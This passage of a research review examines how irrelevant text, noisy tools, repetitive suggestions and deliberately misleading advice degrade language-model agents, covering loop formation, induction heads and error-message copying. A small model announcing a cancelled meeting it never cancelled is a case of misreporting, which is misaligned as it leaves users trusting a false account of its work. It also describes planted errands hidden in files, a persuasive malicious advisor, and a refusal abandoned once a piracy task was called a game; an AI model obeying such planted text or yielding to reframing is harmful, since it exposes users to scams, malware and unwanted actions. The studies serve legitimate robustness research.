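The choice of example games mattered far more than the thoughts. When both examples showed a different chore from the one the agent had to do, GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 27.6% to 1.6%, the June version of GPT-4 from 26.7% to 3.3%, and Claude Opus from 56.6% to 6.6%. One might conclude that irrelevant examples are poison, but another condition argues against this. With six examples, one for each type of chore, the same three models scored 32%, 23.3% and 50%, although five of the six examples were for the wrong chore. What hurt the agents was probably the lack of a relevant example. (The relevant one always came last, closest to the game itself, which may have made the other five easier to ignore.)

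These models are now old, and the placebo text was in the examples, whereas an advisor speaks during the game. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) tested something closer to advice by adding the sentence "Consider possible dependencies among task requirements" to the prompt at every step of a set of household tasks. This vague sentence had little effect, changing the success of six newer models by between −2.8% and +5.2%. Adding a worked example, about a mug that must be heated before it goes on the table, raised the success of three of the six by 11 to 17 percentage points.

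### Does the amount of text matter, or what it says?

An early study, *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023), added one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 easy maths problems, for example that a neighbour rides 8 kilometres to the bus station. The study tested Codex and an early GPT-3.5 on samples of the 58,052 problems made by varying this sentence. The models got every variation right for at most 18% of the problems they had solved without the extra sentence. Sentences that shared words with the problem did more harm, while the size of the irrelevant number made little difference. The models could still solve the problems, since at least one of 20 attempts was right 99.7% of the time. Telling them to feel free to ignore irrelevant information helped.

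Later studies disagree about whether length does harm by itself. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put padding between a problem and its question. With 30,000 tokens of padding (a token is a word or part of one), Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 exam problems word for word, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when the padding was blank space, and even when the model could not attend to it. GPT-4o was less affected. With 30,000 blank tokens, it lost 7 percentage points on maths problems and at most about 3 on the other tests.

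Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes this, at least for looking up a fact in a long text. The argument starts from how a model divides its attention. Each earlier token $j$ gets a score $s_j$, and the share of attention that goes to the evidence, with score $s^*$, is

$$a^* = \frac{e^{s^*}}{e^{s^*} + \sum_{j \neq *} e^{s_j}}.$$

In a made-up example, if the evidence has an attention score of 8 and 1,000 unrelated tokens each score 0, the evidence gets 75% of the attention. If two more tokens that also score 8 are added, its share drops to 30%.

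The experiment had the same result. A model with 1.5 billion parameters had to find a four-digit code in up to 32,000 tokens of text. Neutral filler hardly lowered its accuracy. Statements in the same format as the evidence reduced it to between 11% and 21%, and nearly all of that drop came from statements that gave a different code for the same thing, rather than from those about other things. Liu also objects to hiding the filler, because this leaves gaps between token positions that do not occur in training. In the same look-up task, hidden filler lowered accuracy by 46 points, while visible filler did not lower it.

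Liu's main results come from models with at most 3 billion parameters, and they don't settle the matter for reasoning. On exam questions, 4,096 tokens of blank space cut one model's accuracy from 59.1% to 36.0%, while the same amount of neutral text cut it only to 57.5%. But length can hardly explain the harm done by an advisor, since thirty-five one-sentence suggestions amount to less than a thousand words. A suggested action is also more like one of Liu's contradictory statements than like filler, because it offers a rival answer to the question of what to do next. This is an analogy, and nobody seems to have measured attention in an agent while it receives advice.

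Irrelevant text can hurt an agent even when it contradicts nothing. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that it affects both the steps a model chooses and its arithmetic within them. In *MINTEval* (2026), agents with different kinds of memory generally did worse as the number of irrelevant sentences grew. For an agent that searches its memory, sentences from novels were more harmful than sentences in the style of the facts it needed, because the search returned the novel sentences more often.

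### Noise and model strength

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) compared seven models on eleven tests, including two in which the model acts as a customer-service agent with tools. They added a random document, a random conversation from a chatbot's logs, or a look-alike text, which resembles the question but doesn't help answer it. The table shows how much of its average score each model lost, followed by its scores as a shop's service agent.

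| Model | Average score, no noise | Lost with random document | Lost with look-alike text | Shop, no noise | Shop, random document | Shop, random chat | Shop, look-alike text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80 | 8% | 29% | 74.8 | 70.4 | 40.0 | 25.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 76 | 15% | 25% | 63.9 | 36.1 | 36.1 | 26.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75 | 13% | 21% | 67.8 | 56.9 | 32.2 | 25.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73 | 8% | 26% | 66.9 | 63.5 | 37.7 | 21.7 |
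| Qwen3 30B | 64 | 14% | 36% | 53.9 | 42.6 | 41.7 | 24.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 63 | 22% | 36% | 48.7 | 38.3 | 41.7 | 20.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 8B | 48 | 25% | 45% | 10.2 | 1.7 | 6.1 | 0.8 |

The averages here are arithmetic means. Lee and colleagues use the harmonic mean, which a single very low score drags down. A random document lowers DeepSeek R1 Distill 8B's score by 64% under the harmonic mean, compared with 25% under the arithmetic mean.

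Weaker models lose more of their score to noise, especially to look-alike text, but this pattern doesn't hold among the strongest models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score without noise, yet look-alike text reduced its score by a larger share than it did for the three models just below it. In the shop, a random document barely changed Gemini's score, but a random conversation nearly halved it. A conversation log contains many requests from other people, and the agent may have mistaken some of them for part of its task.

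Lee and colleagues also found that giving models a search tool and a calculator raised scores on clean input but lowered them under every kind of noise. They attribute the drop to agents trusting what their tools return, searching again based on contaminated text, and so collecting more of it. Models also wrote longer reasoning and were right less often when the distracting text was more similar to the question. Longer distractors did not lengthen the reasoning, so the models were apparently checking whether the similar text was relevant.

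Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentNoiseBench*, tested 24 models with unreliable tools and confusing users. They tuned the noise to make a strong model fail while keeping every task solvable, so it was harsher than random noise. In one customer-service test, noisy tools cut GPT-3.5's success rate from 53% to 28% and GPT-5.2's from 81% to 61%. GPT-3.5 lost almost half of its successes and GPT-5.2 a quarter, though the drops in percentage points were closer (25 and 20). Superfluous text in a tool's output was one of the milder problems. Tools that failed altogether did the most damage, presumably because an agent can ignore superfluous text but can't make up for a missing result.

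### Text that looks like part of the job

In the studies so far, nothing told the model to act on the irrelevant text. In *No More, No Less*, Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) tested a situation closer to that of an agent receiving advice. They removed a necessary piece of information from the instructions for each of 89 command-line tasks and put it in a file or output that the agent would come across anyway. Next to it, they placed an instruction to do something the task didn't require. In a database repair task, for example, this extra instruction was to save the computer's kernel version to a file. A good agent would use the information and ignore the extra instruction.

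For one model, MiniMax M2.7, the experiment varied how well the errand fitted the task. The model resisted 88% of errands unrelated to the task, 68% of those that fitted the surrounding files, and 50% of those tailored to the task itself. The necessary information also made the errand beside it more credible, raising the share of errands carried out by 9 to 19 percentage points. An advisor's occasional good advice might likewise make its useless suggestions more persuasive, but the experiment doesn't show this, because the necessary information and the errand appeared together rather than one after the other.

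How well a model solved tasks did not predict how often it resisted errands here. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 73% and 70% of the original tasks, but GPT-5.5 resisted only 27% of the errands it saw, while Claude Opus 4.7 resisted 94%. The errands were harmless, so GPT-5.5 usually completed the original task too, but an agent limited to 20 steps in WebShop could run out of steps if it followed many of them.

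The wording of a wrong answer can affect how often a model repeats it. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) inserted a model's own wrong answer as an earlier turn of the conversation, followed by passages on the topic that did not contain the right answer. Among the replies that committed to an answer, 58.6% repeated the error when the earlier turn had presented it as a best guess, and 81.8% when it had been stated flatly. These errors were plausible rather than random, but the result suggests that a random suggestion could do less harm if the template included a warning about how unreliable its source is.

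### A puzzle that false reports made easier

Random input does not always hurt. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (Zenkri and Brock, 2026) tested language models on a lockbox, a mechanical puzzle with four moving parts that each have two positions. Whether a part can move depends on the positions of the others, and the model has to work out the rules by trying moves. It solves the puzzle if it moves one particular part within 20 steps.

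Zenkri and Brock began with a real robot arm controlled by OpenAI's o1. The model solved 8 of 10 trials whether it saw camera images or received an exact description of every part's position. It misjudged the results of its actions about 22% of the time with images and 5% with descriptions, yet it reached that score within 11 steps with images and needed up to 15 with descriptions. Ten trials are too few to prove much, but the result led them to suspect that the mistakes were helping.

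To test this, they moved to a simulation with GPT-4o, where they could control the errors. After each action, the program reported the opposite of what had happened with a fixed probability, which they varied from 0% to 60% in steps of ten percentage points. The puzzle did not change. They ran 30 trials at each error rate. With accurate reports, GPT-4o solved the puzzle in 7 of 30 trials (23.3%). Its success rate peaked at 2.85 times that level when the error rate was 40%, which implies about 20 of 30, and declined at higher error rates. Fisher's exact test gives a $p$ of about 0.002 for the difference between 0% and 40%. Multiplying this by six, because 40% was the best of six nonzero error rates, gives about 0.01, which is still significant.

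The probable reason is that GPT-4o looped less. Zenkri and Brock counted a loop whenever a sequence of three or more actions occurred at least twice in a trial. Loops occurred in roughly 80% of trials without errors and were about 26% less common at the 40% error rate. Across the experiment, conditions with more loops had less success (correlation −0.69). Success may itself explain part of this correlation, since a successful trial ends early and leaves less time for repeats.

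The agent was certainly not reasoning better. If a part is equally likely to move or stay put, an accurate report carries 1 bit of information, and a report that is wrong 40% of the time carries

$$1 + 0.4\log_2 0.4 + 0.6\log_2 0.6 \approx 0.03 \text{ bits}.$$

GPT-4o therefore did best when it could see almost none of the results of its actions. Picking parts at random might work as well in such a small puzzle, but the study does not compare GPT-4o with a random player. Zenkri and Brock warn that the higher success rate is not evidence of stronger reasoning, and that the models they used are out of date.

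### Why noise frees one agent and derails another

This explanation is inferred from these experiments, none of which tests it directly. An agent that nearly always chooses its most probable action tends, like BUTLER, to repeat an action that has just failed. A false report or random suggestion changes the text the model uses to pick its next action. This may send a stuck agent somewhere better, and if it doesn't, the agent has only lost a step it would have wasted anyway. An agent that is making progress loses at least one useful step to a diversion, and usually a second to return.

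Let $s$ be the share of steps at which the agent is stuck, $e$ the chance that a diversion frees it, $G$ the number of steps it saves by getting free, and $C$ the number of steps that a diversion costs when it is not stuck. Random diversions help on average if

$$s\,e\,G > (1-s)\,C.$$

The same noise can help or hurt an agent, depending on how often the agent is stuck. As a made-up example, if a diversion delays an agent that is making progress by two steps, but has a one-in-four chance of freeing a stuck agent and saving it ten steps, noise helps on average only when the agent is stuck more than 44% of the time. GPT-4o repeated itself in most lockbox trials, so noise had many chances to interrupt the repetition. GPT-3.5 without advice finished 43 of its 50 shopping tasks, so random advice mostly interrupted an agent that was on its way to a purchase. This explanation is at most plausible,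 because the two experiments also differ in the model, the task and the kind of noise.

Wang and colleagues found that noise in the middle of a task usually does more harm than noise near the start or the end. That fits this account reasonably well, because an agent in the middle of a task has a plan that noise can disrupt and still has many decisions to make.

If this account is right, an agent should get random input only when it is stuck. *DORA Explorer* (2026) takes a similar approach. At each step the model decides whether to explore, with instructions to do so only if it is caught in a loop or unsure what to do. In ALFWorld, Llama 3.1 70B chose to explore at 70% of its steps and the 8B version at 11%. Either the larger model was stuck or unsure far more often, which would be surprising, or the two models applied the same instruction very differently. A program could instead detect loops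 by searching the record for repeated actions, which would not depend on the model's judgement.

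## Why does repeated advice trap weaker models?

An advisor can keep giving the same bad suggestion because the agent keeps following it. Suppose an agent in ALFWorld is standing at shelf 2 when BUTLER gets stuck:

1. BUTLER suggests "go to shelf 2".
2. The agent sends that command. It is already there, so the game replies "Nothing happens".
3. The room has not changed, and BUTLER's memory does not store the same reply twice. Its next input is therefore nearly the same as its last one, and it suggests "go to shelf 2" again.

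The loop ends when either model does something different. BUTLER is bad at this, as its solo games showed. The agent has a better chance because its prompt records the failures. If the agent walks away, BUTLER also gets a new observation and may suggest something new. According to Yang and colleagues, GPT-4 could use the first suggestion in a repetitive series and ignore the rest, while GPT-3.5 often got caught in the repetition. They do not report how long the loops lasted.

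### How long should a loop last?

Suppose the agent follows a repeated suggestion with the same probability $f$ every time. After the first wasted step, the chance of at least $k$ more is $f^k$, so the expected number of further wasted steps is

$$f + f^2 + f^3 + \dots = \frac{f}{1-f}.$$

GPT-3.5 followed 23% of BUTLER's suggestions, and GPT-4 followed 15%. If these rates were constant, a loop would last an average of 0.3 further steps for GPT-3.5 and 0.17 for GPT-4, so loops would be very short and the two models would barely differ. At GPT-3.5's rate, fewer than 2% of 35-step games would contain a run of five followed suggestions. An agent would need to follow 90% of suggestions to waste nine further steps on average.

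So if GPT-3.5 did get caught in long loops, its follow rate can't have been the same at every step, and may have been high in particular situations. An agent that is stuck at one step in five, and follows 90% of suggestions when stuck but 5% otherwise, has an average follow rate of 22%. That is close to GPT-3.5's, but this agent would waste nine more steps on average each time it got stuck.

The follow rate may also rise with each repetition. Suppose, as a made-up example, that it starts at 23% and the odds of following double every time. The agent would then follow the second repeat 38% of the time, the third 55% and the sixth 91%. Most loops would still end at once, but about one in 44 would reach ten repeats, and by then the agent would hardly ever stop. At a constant rate of 23%, only about one loop in two million would reach ten.

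Some systems set the follow rate $f$ in advance. Kadkol and Wong (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, trained a small network on grid puzzles with advice from programs written by a language model. These programs sometimes moved in circles or alternated between two actions. The network followed the advice on at most half of its steps, and less often as training went on. When $f$ is at most 0.5, the network is expected to follow at most one more suggestion before it ignores one, so repetitive advice could slow it down but was unlikely to trap it. A language-model agent has no preset follow rate. Its rate depends on everything in its prompt, including earlier suggestions and commands.

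### Why models repeat what is in the prompt

Language models can get into loops without any advisor. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) repeated a sentence up to 100 times, fed the text to a model with 750 million parameters, and measured how likely the model was to write the sentence again. A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the words. The probability kept rising with more copies until it levelled off, which they call self-reinforcement. The model can't have learned this from frequent examples, since only about 0.02% of the sentences in its training text repeat the one before.

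Self-reinforcement occurred even with strings of random words, but it was stronger for sentences that were already probable before any repetition. This is a problem for agents, because a command that an agent has just sent was usually one of its most probable outputs. The risk is greatest when a program always takes the model's most probable output, because random sampling can interrupt the repetition. The program used by Yang and colleagues came close to doing this.

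Part of the cause may be a mechanism called an induction head, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) describe in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. An attention head is a part of a language model that looks up earlier tokens and passes information from them to the current position. An induction head works together with another head in an earlier layer:

1. The earlier head adds to each token some information about the token just before it.
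2. The induction head uses this information to find places where the current token occurred before.
3. It then raises the probability of whatever came next at those places.

After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head makes "sat on the mat" more likely. It does the same with random tokens, so it follows a general copying rule. This is often useful, for instance when a name comes up again in a story. But if an agent's prompt contains "go to shelf 2" several times, the same rule would favour "2" once the agent has written "go to shelf".

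The evidence on induction heads is strongest for small models. When Olsson and colleagues switched off these heads in small models, the models became much worse at using earlier text to predict later text. Their evidence for large models is mainly correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar test with made-up token sequences. With induction heads switched off, performance fell to chance in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. In a model with 3 billion, it fell sharply but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads had little effect. Neither study looked at agents, so the claim that induction heads make agents repeat commands is an inference.

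### Does a record of failure discourage another attempt?

An agent's record contains error messages as well as commands, and these ought to discourage repetition. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured whether they do. The measure is the corrective gain, which is how much less likely a model becomes to repeat an action once its failure is on record. For a context $C$, an action $a$ that fails there, and the resulting error message $o_{\text{fail}}$, the corrective gain is

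$$G = \log \pi(a \mid C) - \log \pi(a \mid C, a, o_{\text{fail}}).$$

The record makes the action less likely if $G$ is positive and more likely if it is negative. $G$ is measured in nats, and a gain of −1 nat means the action became about 2.7 times as likely.

Adding the failure to the record changes two things at once. It puts the wording of the action into the prompt, where the model can copy it, and it tells the model that the action failed. To separate these, Gumaan also tested a neutral reply, $o_{\text{neutral}}$, which acknowledges the action without reporting whether it worked. This splits the gain into a copying term and a meaning term:

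$$\text{copying} = \log \pi(a \mid C, a, o_{\text{neutral}}) - \log \pi(a \mid C)$$

$$\text{meaning} = \log \pi(a \mid C, a, o_{\text{fail}}) - \log \pi(a \mid C, a, o_{\text{neutral}})$$

$$-G = \text{copying} + \text{meaning}$$

If a model makes good use of error messages, the meaning term should be strongly negative.

The main test used a simulated office with twelve tools for things like files, contacts and calendars. Gumaan made each failed call by changing a correct one in a fixed way, such as writing "find_contacts" instead of "find_contact". Gumaan gave all six models these failed calls and calculated the probability of each call directly, without letting the models generate anything. In the table, the repeat probability is the failed call's probability among four candidates: the failed call, the correct one and two other wrong ones. The last column shows how often the model's most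 probable output after the failure was an exact copy of the failed call. Before the failure, this rate was 0% for every model.

| Model (parameters) | Corrective gain | Copying | Meaning | Repeat probability, before → after | Exact repeats after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 (135 million) | −23.9 | 21.7 | 2.2 | 0.14 → 0.88 | 43% |
| SmolLM2 (360 million) | −18.6 | 16.1 | 2.5 | 0.12 → 0.75 | 41% |
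| Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion) | −13.9 | 9.9 | 4.0 | 0.01 → 0.60 | 3% |
| Qwen3 (0.6 billion) | −21.5 | 18.3 | 2.8 | 0.01 → 0.30 | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 (1.2 billion) | −12.4 | 9.4 | 3.3 | 0.01 → 0.25 | 0% |
| SmolLM2 (1.7 billion) | −13.9 | 11.7 | 2.2 | 0.05 → 0.48 | 27% |

(In two rows, the terms miss the total by up to 0.5, perhaps because some calls lack a score under one of the conditions.)

The gain was negative for all six models, and the average probability of a repeat rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Copying accounts for 83% of the effect, while the meaning term is small and has the wrong sign. For three of the six models, a repeat was more likely after a message that the call had failed than after one that it had succeeded. Gumaan attributes this to error messages often naming the tool and the argument again, which gives the model more to copy.

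The correct call also became more likely, because it shares most of its words with the failed one, but the failed call gained much more, a difference of 13 nats. When the record showed a different failed call instead, the call being scored gained far less, so most of the effect comes from the exact wording.

Three of the models also took a second test, which was to repair short Python programs using error messages from the Python interpreter. The gain was again negative, at about −1 nat per token in both tests. In the second test, the error messages did push the models slightly away from the failed program, but the copying term was typically about 60 times as large as this effect.

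Gumaan concludes that larger models copy less but do not read errors better. This fits the three SmolLM2 models well, since their copying term falls from 21.7 to 16.1 to 11.7 as size increases, while their meaning term stays between 2.2 and 2.5. But SmolLM2 is the only family tested at more than one size, so the conclusion rests on three models. Nearly all the exact repeats also come from this family.

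### Changing the record

If copying causes the repetition, changing the error message should have little effect and removing the failed call should have a large one. Gumaan found this when measuring probabilities. Neither shortening the error message to a single category nor adding a hint about how to correct the call made a clear difference. Quoting the failed call a second time in the error message made a repeat somewhat more likely. After the same call had failed twice, another repeat was 3.3 nats more likely than after one failure, and after three failures it was 4.0 nats more likely. This resembles the self-reinforcement in ordinary text. In a loop between two models, repeated words may build up in the prompt even faster, because they appear in both the advisor's suggestion and the agent's command.

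Replacing the failed call with a short description, such as "an argument was badly formatted", removed 76% of the effect. A bare note that attempt 1 had failed worked at least as well, so the benefit came from leaving out the call, not from the diagnosis. An instruction not to repeat failed calls did not measurably change the probability of a repeat.

Gumaan then let the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model choose its own actions in 24 office tasks, with at most six steps each. The program always took the model's most probable output.

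| Change to the program | Tasks solved | Failed calls that repeat an earlier failure | Runs that end in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: the full record stays in the prompt | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Instruction not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Description instead of the failed call | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Failed attempt deleted | 33% | 80% | 67% |
| Exact failed call banned | 42% | 8% | 12% |
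| Description and ban | 33% | 7% | 4% |

Deleting the failed attempt was the worst option. It returns the prompt to what it was before the mistake, so a model that always gives its most probable output makes the same mistake again. An advisor would make this worse because it could repeat a suggestion that the agent has no record of trying. More random sampling would make deletion less harmful.

When the model is about to finish writing a call that has already failed, the ban blocks the last token. This greatly reduced exact repeats but did not always lead the model to a better approach. In one task, the model had repeated the same faulty file-writing command five times. With the ban, it kept the command and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument. The repeat count treats these as new calls, so the 8% in the table understates how often the model stayed stuck. A permanent ban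 could also block valid calls in ALFWorld, where "go to shelf 2" fails only while the agent is already there.

The instruction raised the number of tasks the agent solved from 10 to 14 of 24, while the description and the ban brought no improvement. The instruction's effect on repetition could not be distinguished from chance. (One passage of the paper describes the instruction as increasing repetition, but the published rates fell from 31% to 24%.) Breaking a loop frees up steps, but the agent still has to use them well. In 18% of its actions, this small model wrote prose instead of a tool call, for example announcing that it had cancelled a meeting without cancelling it.

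### Is the record harmful or helpful?

These results do not transfer easily to GPT-3.5 and BUTLER. Gumaan studied calls that an agent had made itself, with no advisor, and the models were far smaller than GPT-3.5. A line through the six results reaches zero corrective gain at 37.6 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time gives estimates from 20 to 79 billion. Gumaan reports the figure mainly to warn against relying on it.

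Whether the gain is positive or negative may also depend on where the mistake comes from. The failed calls in the probability test were artificial, and none was a model's most probable output before the failure, so their probability had plenty of room to rise. An agent's own mistake has less room because the model was already likely to make it. In the 24 office tasks, where the mistakes were the model's own, even this very small model repeated them much less often with the full record (31%) than with the failed attempt deleted (80%).

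Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, found the same in a larger model, Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters. They paused the model at 300 points as it solved programming puzzles by calling tools, and either kept or deleted the record of its latest call. The model repeated that call 3.3% of the time when the record was kept and 48.8% of the time when it was deleted. Most of these calls may not have failed, but repeating them right away was usually pointless.

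They also tested the wording of the record at 150 points where the model had looped. The model repeated the call 15.3% of the time with the original record, 17.6% with a one-line statement of the call and its result, 18.9% with only the result and no mention that the model had made the call, and 43.3% with no record. If copying were the main cause of these repeats, leaving the call out of the record should probably have reduced them. Copying therefore looks like a smaller problem for an 8-billion-parameter model acting on its own than for Gumaan's models.

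Advice may differ, because an advisor can add a command to the record that the agent would not have chosen. Without advice, GPT-3.5 left shelf 2 for shelf 3. In that way, BUTLER's "go to shelf 2" was more like one of Gumaan's artificial mistakes than one of GPT-3.5's own, so copying could have raised its probability more. This could explain how advice starts loops that an agent would not enter alone, but none of these studies tests it.

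GPT-3.5 may also have been trapped because it lacked a record of what it had done. Auto-GPT agents retrieve some of their earlier steps from a memory, and Yang and colleagues do not say how much of it GPT-3.5 could see at each step. But the model wrote that it was checking shelf 2 again, so it must have had some record of the first visit.

### Do larger models still get into loops?

Larger models still loop, even with a complete record. Chen and colleagues count a run as looping if the agent makes the same call twice and gets the same result. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 looped in 29.0% of runs with its full history, and in 57.3% when the program summarised older steps to save space. When the summaries listed every past action, loop rates were still between 52.0% and 62.7%. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite looped more often when the summary included a structured list of actions than with any of the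 other four kinds of shortened history tested.

Runs with loops also failed more often. With summaries, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of its looping runs and 12% of its other runs. Difficult tasks may cause both the loops and the failures, so the difference does not show how many tasks the model would have solved without looping.

A program that refused repeated calls and returned the earlier result did not help much. Qwen3 still proposed a call it had already made in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the program, and it solved about as many tasks as before. Chen and colleagues had more success with training. For each repeated action, they trained the model to prefer the next non-repeating action in the same run. This reduced the 8-billion-parameter model's loop rate from 57.3% to 6.1%, but its success rate hardly changed (25.1% to 25.9%). Some of the reduction may come from giving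 up sooner, since the trained model ended the task 24.0% of the time at points where it had previously looped, up from 3.6%. For the 32-billion-parameter version, the loop rate fell from 38.5% to 12.9% and the success rate rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

*TIDE* (2026) reports how often 17 models looped without an advisor, and the most capable ones hardly looped at all. It counts an action as part of a loop if it belongs to a sequence that leads nowhere and that the agent has only just completed. In ALFWorld, 11 of the models spent less than 1% of their actions in loops. In WebShop, the share fell from 36.7% for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters to 5.7% for one with 30 billion, and it was zero for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are much lower than Chen and colleagues' partly because *TIDE* counts individual actions, whereas Chen and colleagues count a whole run as looping if it contains one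 repeated call.

Larger models can also get stuck in loops. For the open model gpt-oss-120b, 9.5% of ALFWorld actions and 9.2% of WebShop actions were in loops, far more than for several smaller models. Reasoning before each action does not reliably prevent looping. Phi-4 looped in 2.6% of its WebShop actions, while its reasoning version looped in 35.7%. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), which tested agents on security and other tasks, found that one unnamed model made the same tool call at least three times in a row in 12.4% of its samples, and another did so in 28.9%.

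Copying may not explain all of these loops. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) cites work that traces some loops in reasoning models to avoidance of a correct but harder action. If so, an agent may return to an easy action because it has found nothing else it is likely to try, and an advisor that keeps suggesting the easy action would make the harder one even less likely. The study also found that agents with access to email and a chat service could get stuck in long, costly conversations with each other. These loops were also between two models, but both could act, whereas BUTLER only advised GPT-3.5.

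## Do the models of 2026 still follow misleading advice?

The most capable recent models get into loops less often, so repetitive advice probably harms them less than it harmed GPT-3.5. Misleading advice can still make them fail. In two studies from the autumn of 2026, models that solved most tasks alone failed many of them after a plausible suggestion to do something wrong. The share of successes they lost ranged from almost none to more than half, and differences in design probably explain much of that range. The models in these studies, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, are no longer the strongest available, so the results may not hold for the newest ones.

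### An advisor that knows the right answer

Robinson and colleagues tested six models as agents, with GPT-5 as the advisor throughout. For each decision, GPT-5 had the answer and wrote one or two sentences of advice. The researchers instructed it to give reasons instead of asking for trust, and encouraged it to appeal to emotion as well as logic.

The agents did three kinds of task. In web navigation, the agent follows links through copies of real websites to find a safe download of a video game. It fails if it lands on a virus or runs out of moves, and it gets four times as many moves as the shortest route needs. In online purchases, it must pick the best of four real listings for the same kind of item, one of which is a scam. In code changes, it must pick the only one of four proposed changes to a program that properly repairs a security hole, and it cannot run the code.

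One purchase was a 1969 Chevrolet Camaro. The helpful advisor recommended a car with more than $35,000 of recent work and warned that a $40,000 convertible was suspiciously cheap. The malicious advisor recommended the convertible because it cost half as much as the others. Both advisors cited the convertible's low price, so the agent could not have decided which advisor to believe by checking it.

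| Success rate, % | Alone | Malicious advice | Helpful advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web navigation (4 tasks) | 79.2 | 29.2 | 83.3 |
| Online purchases (10 tasks) | 67.8 | 21.7 | 91.7 |
| Code changes (10 tasks) | 66.7 | 40.8 | 98.3 |
| Grok 4.5 | 67.2 | 30.0 | 83.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 68.9 | 23.3 | 88.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 73.3 | 25.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 74.4 | 46.7 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 71.7 | 28.3 | 100.0 |
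| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71.7 | 30.0 | 75.0 |
| Average | 71.2 | 30.6 | 91.1 |

Malicious advice lowered the agents' success rate by 40.6 percentage points on average, and helpful advice raised it by 19.9. The agents already succeeded 71% of the time, so their success rate had much more room to fall than to rise. Helpful advice removed about 69% of the failures, and malicious advice removed about 57% of the successes. By this rough measure, the agents had little discernment, since they followed good advice only slightly more readily than bad advice.

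Success rates fell under malicious advice in all 18 combinations of model and task type. These results are not independent, because every model faced the same 24 tasks, but the overall fall is very unlikely to be due to chance. Results for single models are much less certain. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 75% to zero in web navigation, but that category has only four tasks, so each one counts for 25 percentage points.

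The small number of tasks also makes it hard to tell whether models that do better alone are better at resisting bad advice. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the two have little to do with each other. Across the 18 combinations, the correlation was 0.28, which is not statistically significant. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.7, so a fairly strong connection is still possible.

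A supplementary test used ten puzzles from Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto goals and can get them permanently stuck. Malicious advice lowered the agents' scores by 20.0 points, and helpful advice raised them by 18.3. Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.8 did not get worse under malicious advice, although both had lost many points in the main tasks.

The set-up gave the agents little reason to be suspicious. Their prompt described the advice as "what another player thinks you should do" and didn't hint that the other player might want them to fail. It also presented web navigation as a game. Grok 4.5 had refused one of these tasks because it involved pirated software, but cooperated once the prompt called it a game. An agent that expects some advisors to be hostile might do better, and a simple warning did recover part of the loss.

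### Judging an action and taking it

Robinson and colleagues also asked the models to rate the advised action from −1 (completely against the goal) to +1 (the best possible move). On average, the models rated harmful advice −0.47 and helpful advice +0.54. Each of the six models had an average rating below zero for harmful advice and above zero for helpful advice.

So the models could usually tell good advice from bad when asked, but often followed the bad advice anyway. Robinson and colleagues attribute this to naive trust. On this view, the models can evaluate advice but don't unless something prompts them to. That would be fairly good news, because getting an agent to use an ability is easier than giving it a new one.

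However, averages can't prove that an agent took actions it would have rated as harmful. Suppose a model rates 60% of harmful suggestions at −0.92 and the other 40% at +0.20, for an average of −0.47. If it follows only the suggestions it rates above zero, it still follows 40% of the harmful advice without acting against its own ratings. To lower success by 41 points, though, nearly all of these suggestions would have to come up in tasks the model can solve alone. That is unlikely, because a model should misjudge advice mostly in tasks it finds hard. There is probably a gap between judging and acting, but measuring it would require each model's rating and choice for the same decision.

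The answer format may explain part of the gap. When the agents acted, their instructions allowed them to write only a number or a letter. The request for a rating made them consider whether the advice was good, which they also needed to do before acting. If they had been required to write an assessment before each choice, they might have followed less of the advice without becoming any less trusting.

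The paper also leaves unclear whether the models saw the advisor's arguments when they gave their ratings. If they saw only the action, the persuasive wording may have impaired their judgement itself. The gap would then be between judging with a persuasive argument and judging without one, and asking an agent to think before it acts would help less.

The ratings would also be a poor guide in some situations, such as web navigation, where helpful advice averaged only +0.05 and harmful advice −0.62. Robinson and colleagues suggest that the sites looked so dangerous that the models rated nearly every move poorly. An agent that followed only advice with clearly positive ratings would have rejected much of the good advice. It would do better to compare the advised move with its alternatives.

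### A wrong suggestion from the user

*XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a more ordinary situation, in which the user has a wrong idea about how to solve a problem. It is named after the XY problem, where someone asks for help with an attempted solution X instead of the underlying problem Y. For example, a driver might ask how to install a louder stereo when the underlying problem is a rattling engine.

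The team, from Google DeepMind, added a misleading suggestion to the tasks of six existing benchmarks:

1. A language model receives the task and its correct solution. (For customer service, hand-written rules do this job.)
2. It writes a plausible suggestion that would lead to failure, starting with "I think" and avoiding words like "maybe".
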